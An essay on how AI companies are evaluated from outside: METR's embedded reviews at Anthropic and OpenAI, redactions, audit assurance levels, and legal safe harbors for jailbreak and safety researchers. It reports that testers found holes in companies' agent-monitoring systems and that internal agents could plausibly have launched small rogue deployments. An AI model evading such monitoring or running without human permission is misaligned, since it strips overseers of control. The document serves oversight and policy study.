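AI companies increasingly use agents to do their own work and run monitoring systems to catch agents that misbehave. Customers never interact with these systems, so outside researchers can test them only if the company invites them. In early 2026, Anthropic let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking part of its monitoring, and the employee found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI then let one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spend three weeks on its system, and they also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

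In the four-company pilot, METR examined what might happen if such monitoring failed, specifically whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It received each company's most capable internal model, the model's raw reasoning and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March 2026, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this conclusion to become less reassuring within months as models improved.

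Access can also reveal that a company's public account is more confident than its private one. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

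After reading the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less reason to question Anthropic's position.

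### What evaluators had to leave out

METR examined the speedup further in an 11-week assessment, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate varied with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

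METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't fully judge which estimate of the acceleration is best. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

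Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so any agreement that lets the company redact non-public information can allow it to remove most of her evidence, even if it acts in good faith. The company can then control how much support readers see for her conclusion, even if it can't veto the conclusion itself.

METR reported a different limit in its four-company pilot. It depends on good relations with the companies, and it acknowledged that this influenced how it designed the pilot and which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though a customer choosing between two of them might have found a comparison more useful than anything else in the report. METR stands by its conclusions.

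Companies have reason to worry that attackers could steal evaluators' access or data. In March 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near misses. A thief who took over an account with employee-like access could do far more damage. That is a good reason to make evaluators work on the company's own equipment, but it doesn't justify controlling their conclusions.

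### Shorter and narrower invitations

Most invited testers get much less than METR does. OpenAI's red-team network, which opened to applicants in 2023, recruits individual experts and pays them for specific projects, often under confidentiality agreements. OpenAI has had biology specialists try their own scenarios on a model with no safety refusals. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert compared with a novice, and OpenAI included the exercise in its public model reports. Experts like these can catch a dangerous laboratory instruction that a computer scientist would miss, but OpenAI decides which model they see and what to do with their answers.

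Vetted-access programs for security researchers are meant to help them find flaws in software rather than in the model. A company checks who the researcher is, then gives her a model with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks. She may discover weaknesses in the model along the way, but permission to use it on her own software doesn't by itself allow her to attack the model. She would need to check the program's terms before trying.

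Government institutes can test for dangers that private evaluators may lack the clearance to study. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it gave the American and British institutes and several private evaluators early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. It said it published their findings "where possible and relevant". Readers therefore often learn a government's findings from the company's summary, and more often now that the American institute has stopped publishing its research. Both institutes depend on the company's consent.

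### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it provides | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
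| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors at the higher levels would need access to staff, models' internal workings, training processes, and records of computing use and decision-making. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on its own premises. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire when those conditions change. METR's pilot report, for example, applies to a single month.

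METR's recent work at Anthropic has several features of AAL-2, including interviews, access to private data, and questions about the whole company. But the levels describe only how much the auditor can verify. An auditor could reach AAL-2 and still publish a report so heavily redacted that readers cannot check its conclusions.

The proposal also tries to weaken companies' influence over their auditors. It calls for standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. A new body would oversee the auditors, as one does for US accounting firms. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would probably gain work from the plan. That is a reason to examine the details, though they also have the most experience with such audits.

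California's Senate Bill 53 relies more on government. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law. It describes a division of labor in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies get the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and should make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

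California's law requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to give any evaluator access. Companies therefore still choose who evaluates them. State officials could check whether a company made a false statement about a test it ran, but they would have trouble finding a flaw that nobody had tested for.

### A few insiders or many outsiders

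Apollo Research objects to testing only finished models, partly because the risk often depends as much on the company's controls as on the model, and because models can recognize that they are being tested. Outsiders couldn't have found any of the vulnerabilities in the monitoring systems, which supports the point about controls.

Deep access doesn't always reveal more, however. In 2025, ordinary users noticed a decline in Claude's answers that Anthropic's evaluations had not detected. Users' languages, habits and problems vary much more than those of six evaluators can.

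Suppose a company's systems contain 100 flaws, of which 60 are visible to customers and 40 only to insiders. An embedded team with a 50% chance of finding each flaw would find about 50. A hundred outsiders working separately, each with a 3% chance of finding any given visible flaw, would find about 57 of the 60 (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%) and none of the other 40. The two groups together would find about 79. With different numbers, the embedded team could easily find more flaws than the outsiders, but the outsiders would still find none of the hidden ones.

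A few people with deep access are clearly better at finding flaws in training, internal agents and private claims about risk, but adding testers helps more than deepening access when the goal is to find how a public product fails different people.

An uninvited researcher who publishes her prompts lets anyone repeat the experiment, at least until the company changes the model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can apply known standards to secret books, but an AI evaluator has to use her own judgment, which other researchers can't correct if they can't see the evidence. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face similarly says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

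Some critics doubt that evaluators chosen by a company can check it at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

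METR's record counts against the strongest version of this criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report and said it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample and the questions made the results weak evidence about overall risk. For its reviews of that report, METR read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic later gave METR more access.

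One such case can't show what Anthropic would do if METR called for it to stop a profitable release. METR has also assessed the risk in the two organizations' dealings so far as low, so their relationship hasn't yet been tested under the hardest conditions. Still, METR has published criticisms that nobody without inside access could have made, so Gyges is wrong to treat invited evaluators' work as having no value as a check, though right that they lack a regulator's power.

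Even a perfectly independent METR couldn't replace uninvited researchers, because the company it evaluates also has to agree to the subject. OpenAI's first embedded assessments concentrate on whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch models that do. A researcher with an ordinary account can choose to study questions that nobody in that program is assigned, such as whether ChatGPT gives women worse financial advice.

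### Who never gets an invitation

Invited evaluators can now examine some areas that were closed to outsiders, including training runs, internal-only models and the monitoring of a company's own agents. They can also test a model with its filters off without risking a ban. But an invitation from OpenAI doesn't let them examine the hospital or insurer that pays to use its model. Six evaluators at OpenAI would be no more able than one outside it to see the leak that gave a mother her daughter's test results.

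Small deployers could invite evaluators themselves, but few could support an assessment like METR's at Anthropic, which occupied two and a half people for 11 weeks. Doing the same for 1,000 deployers would take more than 500 person-years. A hospital's chatbot needs much less testing. At one week each, about 20 people could test 1,000 such products in a year, which is realistic if the deployers pay and their suppliers agree. Ordinary security testers would do most of this work, rather than the specialists now working inside AI companies.

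AI companies have no general duty in the United States to let evaluators in, and the incentive to volunteer is weakest for those with the most to hide. Readers can infer little from a company's absence from METR's pilot, since the company could have refused, left quietly or never received an offer. Unless a government obtains the power to inspect companies that invite no evaluators, outside scrutiny of them will depend on whistleblowers and on researchers who test without an invitation.

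## Safe harbors for AI research

Researchers who test without an invitation would have less to fear if companies promised in advance not to punish them. Longpre and colleagues drafted such promises in March 2024, and the bug bounty platform HackerOne has offered its clients a shorter version since January 2026. Either would extend protection to people looking for many more kinds of flaw, but the company would still choose which of its systems they may test.

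### The legal promise

In the 2024 draft, a company promises not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. It also makes four specific commitments:

- It won't make claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) if the researcher bypasses technical protections.
- It considers the research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and similar state laws.
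- It waives any terms of use that would prohibit the research, but only for that research.
- If somebody else takes legal action against the researcher, it will take steps to make known that she acted in good faith.

A company's promise not to threaten a researcher matters almost as much as its promise not to sue her, because a cease-and-desist letter can itself increase her legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). If the company treats her work as authorized, a criminal hacking charge should also be harder to prove, although the company can't stop a prosecutor from bringing one.

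Several AI companies had already made similar promises to security researchers. Longpre and colleagues found those promises too narrow, because they covered traditional problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. The 2024 draft covers any behavior of the AI system, including outputs that the usage policy prohibits. A researcher who got a chatbot to write hate speech would have the same protection as one who found a way into a stranger's account.

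After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor in January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre's team thought it was still unclear which activities this covered. OpenAI's usage policies now prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher would want written confirmation before relying on the 2024 wording. Cohere, another model developer, at the time allowed adversarial attacks on its models if testers immediately reported any prohibited output and used it only to document the attack.

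### The technical promise

A company could keep all its legal promises and still close a researcher's account. So in the technical safe harbor, it promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and to reinstate any that it penalizes by mistake. It also promises not to limit research because the results might hurt its interests. Researchers could submit proposals for independent review and could appeal account restrictions.

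Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to run this. In one, the company lets universities, nonprofits or government bodies approve researchers in advance. Each organization gets its own API keys and is responsible for any misuse of them. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could undermine this system by choosing very few partners or leaving out its critics.

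The other option is to review accounts after the company's software has flagged them. A researcher would register her project beforehand, listing her API key, her institution, her timeline and the sensitive topics that would violate the usage policy. If the software flagged an account without a registration, the company could suspend it as usual. If it flagged hers, staff would check three things:

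1. Does she belong to a recognized research institution?
2. Do the violations match her registered topics and timeline?
3. Is there any evidence that she broke the disclosure policy, for example by publishing a flaw without notice?

If she passed all three checks and the company was still worried, it could suspend the account, but it would contact her institution and explain why. She could then appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

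Registration would help the company tell careful researchers from persistent abusers. But the first check, for institutional affiliation, would exclude many people who find flaws on their own. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, might have failed it, since the paper lists no institution beside his name. A company could include them by also accepting a record of responsible reports.

### What the researcher promises

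In return, the researcher agrees to test only systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She must not disrupt the service, destroy data or intentionally access other people's information. If a flaw exposes such information, she has to stop testing, report it immediately and delete her copies.

The duties that safe harbors place on researchers protect customers, but they also limit what researchers can learn. If a chatbot shows a researcher a stranger's file, she can prove that the leak exists but can't keep testing to find out how often it happens. The company would have to work that out from its own records.

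The duty to stay in scope has a larger effect. The 2024 draft expands the types of flaw that researchers may look for, but not the list of systems they may test. A company could adopt every clause and allow researchers to jailbreak its chatbot, but still exclude the agent that reads its customers' email.

### Who decides what counts as good faith

Longpre and colleagues' most important condition for a legal safe harbor is that the company doesn't have sole discretion over who is acting in good faith. They want good faith judged after the research, based on what the researcher did, and by a court if necessary. Anyone could qualify, including a critic whom no company would have approved, but researchers couldn't be certain in advance that they would be protected.

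Anthropic still decides for itself who qualifies for its safe harbor. Under the bounty rules it published in May 2026, it won't pursue legal action if, "in our sole determination", a researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy. The disclosure program it closed that month had the same clause, as does its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025).

Anthropic also says it will "generally presume" good faith if the researcher follows its guidelines. That makes the outcome fairly predictable for someone who finds an ordinary security flaw, but less so for someone studying how often an AI system fails. One guideline is to avoid exploiting a flaw beyond what is "minimally required" to prove it exists. A tester who triggers the same leak 20 times to estimate its frequency has arguably done more than that. Anthropic may never use its discretion against a careful researcher, but she can't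 be sure of that when she plans her experiment.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's safe harbor covers jailbreaks. Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email, but the safe harbor applies to research done "in accordance with this Policy", and the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. Anthropic could settle the question by adding a sentence that extends the safe harbor to people who report jailbreaks to that email address.

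### HackerOne's standard wording

HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20 for companies that run programs on its platform. A company adopts it by changing a setting, which adds a badge to the program's page.

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* makes three promises. It exempts good-faith AI research from any of its terms that would interfere with the work. It won't sue or report the researcher, even if she bypasses technical protections. And if someone else takes legal action against her, it will take steps to make her good faith known. The promise not to report her goes further than the 2024 draft, under which a company could decline to sue and still report her to the police.

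The definition of good-faith research is also broader than the Justice Department's, because it includes work on any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". A chatbot that gives women worse financial advice fits this description more easily than it fits "security flaw". But the researcher must use her results mainly to make the system, or "those who use such AI system", safer or more secure. If an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, the employer is the user, so on a strict reading, research that protects only the applicants might not qualify.

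HackerOne describes the third promise as "supporting researchers if third parties pursue claims", but the actual wording only requires the company to make a researcher's good faith known, if she asks and to the extent that it has the information. The company doesn't have to provide a lawyer or pay her costs. Suppose the insurer adopts this safe harbor, a researcher jailbreaks its claims assistant, and the upstream provider sues her for breaching its usage policy. A letter from the insurer could show that she meant no harm, but the provider wouldn't need to prove bad intent to show that she broke the contract.

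The statement contains no promise about accounts. The exemption from the company's terms would give a banned researcher a good argument on appeal, but a company that reserves the right to close any account could still close hers.

Adoption also "does not change the program scopes", according to HackerOne, so a company can display the badge while leaving its main model out of the program. The wording leaves it unclear whether someone who tests that model anyway is protected. The statement begins by protecting research on any AI system the company owns or controls, but the promise about technical protections mentions only "the AI system in scope".

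A program's other rules may also hinder research. Pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (May 2026) examined the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account and found that 131 (22%) prohibited automated tools and only two explicitly allowed them. These counts are approximate because pwnkit, which makes an automated testing tool, sorted the policies with a keyword search. Where automation is banned, a researcher who needs 3,000 attempts to find a rare failure has to type each prompt by hand, which makes a legal promise of little use to her.

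In addition, 135 programs (23%, some counted among the others) had paused submissions. HackerOne's wording protects research "reported to us while this program is active", so a researcher could lose protection if a program pauses before she reports her findings.

In its guidance, HackerOne agrees with the 2024 proposal that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and adds that the company shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne says a company and a researcher who disagree should look to best practices. But the statement that companies adopt contains none of this, and HackerOne names nobody to settle a dispute. Best practices are also an unreliable guide in this field. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers had widely different ideas about which attacks were acceptable, when to notify a company and whether to publish prompts.

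### Who has adopted it

HackerOne's announcement and guidance don't name any company that has adopted the AI safe harbor. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but customers don't have to adopt the safe harbor. In the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bounty, the field for the AI safe harbor was blank, which gives researchers nothing to rely on, though it isn't a refusal. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to a request for comment.

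Anthropic's closed disclosure program shows that a safe harbor badge can leave unclear who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne's record listed the program as having adopted the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, an older promise that covers traditional security research. But in the program's own text, Anthropic reserved the "sole determination" of good faith for itself, which HackerOne advises against. The Gold Standard field is blank for the bounty that replaced the program, so researchers may have lost that protection in the merger.

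The Gold Standard's history suggests that companies could be slow to adopt the AI version. HackerOne introduced the Gold Standard in 2022 and calls it widely adopted, but pwnkit found it in 171 of the 590 programs (29%). Other programs may have written their own safe harbors. New programs now get the Gold Standard by default, but companies have to turn on the AI safe harbor themselves.

### Objections and replies

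A criminal could claim to be a researcher to cover for misuse. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on obeying the law and the disclosure rules, so someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would not qualify when their conduct was reviewed afterward. This is convincing for lawsuits, because the company loses nothing by waiting to sue. It is less convincing for account bans, because a company that leaves an account open can't take back dangerous instructions once the model has produced them. Registering researchers reduces the risk, but someone could steal a registered researcher's key. A company could promise not to ban researchers but keep its strictest filters on for subjects such as biological weapons. Longpre and colleagues say the trade-offs need more empirical study.

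**Published jailbreaks.** The usual 90-day confidentiality period suits software bugs that engineers can patch. A jailbreak may still work after 90 days, possibly on several companies' models, so a researcher who follows the rules could still help abusers by publishing it. Anthropic's bounty rules avoid this by asking researchers to wait for the company's written confirmation before disclosing a flaw. But the rules set no deadline for that confirmation, so Anthropic could postpone an embarrassing result indefinitely. A better rule would let researchers publish the failure rate and the general method after 90 days, but require them to withhold working prompts on the most dangerous subjects for longer.

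Reviewing every suspended user's claim to be a researcher would be expensive for companies. With registration, a company only has to review people who registered. Suppose its software flags 10,000 accounts in a month and 50 belong to registered researchers. If each takes an hour to check, the company spends 50 hours on reviews and can treat the other 9,950 accounts as before. Universities could take over some of the checking. Protecting trade secrets may be harder, and Longpre's team acknowledges a tension between admitting more researchers and making sure they all respect confidentiality.

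A company's safe harbor does not change criminal law, so an illegal image remains illegal even if the company permitted the test that produced it. The 2024 proposal recommends that governments issue guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors for testing whether models produce illegal content. Britain's planned defense for authorized testers is one example.

**Safe harbors don't bind upstream providers.** HackerOne's statement explicitly doesn't bind third parties. GitHub partly addresses this problem. Before it shares details of a report with another affected company, it notifies the researcher and gets that company's commitment not to take legal action against her. It reveals her identity only with her written permission. This makes reporting safer, but it doesn't authorize the test that comes before the report.

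Separate promises from each company may not help much with a product like the hospital's chatbot, which has four owners. If each had a 29% chance of adopting a safe harbor, as in pwnkit's count, and they decided independently, the chance that all four would have one is about 0.7% (0.29⁴). Companies influence each other, so the figure could be higher. But if even one refused, the researcher would still be exposed to legal action from that company.

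### What governments could add

The Justice Department could extend its 2022 charging policy to AI safety research without waiting for Congress. HackerOne has asked the department for guidance on AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the existing policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". An extension would mainly help researchers whose access might be unauthorized.

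Congress could go further by barring companies from suing over good-faith AI research. Such a law could apply to every company that owns part of the hospital's chatbot, including those that would never make a voluntary promise. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* reports that a number of commenters wanted a safe harbor for researchers and perhaps for some auditors.

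The federal proposals announced in 2026 emphasize official evaluations instead. Under the framework in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), developers couldn't release covered models until an independent audit confirmed that they met federal standards. The full name of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes "Independent Evaluation". According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws.

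Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. The government could block a model only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

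Official evaluations would do little for a researcher who tests without an invitation. Three House members outlined another bill, the SAFE AI Act, in November. In the announcement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and "an outside set of eyes", but don't mention legal protection for researchers. They were still asking experts for comments on the text, so they had time to add that protection.

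Campaigners haven't made safe harbors a priority either. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organizations demanded mandatory independent audits. They also listed other measures that deserve attention, including whistleblower protections but not protection for outside researchers.

Some state proposals would protect AI companies rather than the people who find flaws in their models. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan, backed by the nonprofit Fathom, to give companies some legal immunity if they prove that they follow safety standards. Voluntary third-party panels would do the testing. Lawyers might call this immunity a safe harbor too.

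### Whether safe harbors increase reporting

Computer security has had safe harbors for years, but there seems to be little direct evidence that a legal promise by itself brings in more reports. Bug bounties increase the number of reported flaws, often at a lower cost than a company's own security work. But bounties also offer money and a place to send reports, so their success can't be credited to the legal promise.

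Comparing programs that have a safe harbor with those that don't is also misleading. Pwnkit scored programs on how ready they were for AI testing tools, and one of the six factors in the score was whether a program had the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. It found that 20 of the 21 best programs had it and called it the strongest single predictor of readiness, but some of that relationship exists because the safe harbor counted toward the score. Companies that already welcome researchers are also probably more willing to adopt a safe harbor.

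HackerOne could run a better test because it knows when each company adopted the AI safe harbor. It could compare the change in valid reports after that date with the change at similar companies that hadn't adopted it. Adoption doesn't change a program's scope, so a larger increase at the adopting companies would be easier to attribute to the legal promise, provided rewards stayed the same. Counting only valid reports would keep a surge of AI-written submissions from being mistaken for an effect of the safe harbor.

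### Obstacles and remedies

The table assumes that a company adopts each safe harbor in full, that the Justice Department extends its policy to AI safety research, and that the researcher follows the rules. None of the four remedies would give testers access to a system if its owner doesn't allow testing.

| Obstacle | 2024 legal safe harbor | 2024 technical safe harbor | HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Extended Justice Department policy |
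|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit by the company that adopts it | Removed | Untouched | Removed | Untouched |
| That company's terms against jailbreaking | Removed | Untouched | Removed | Untouched |
| Account ban | Untouched | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched |
| Federal hacking charge | Reduced | Untouched | Reduced | Reduced |
| Company's sole discretion over good faith | Removed | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched |
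| Criminal law on abuse images | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Upstream provider's refusal | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Systems left out of scope | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Bans on accessing other users' data or disrupting a live system | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
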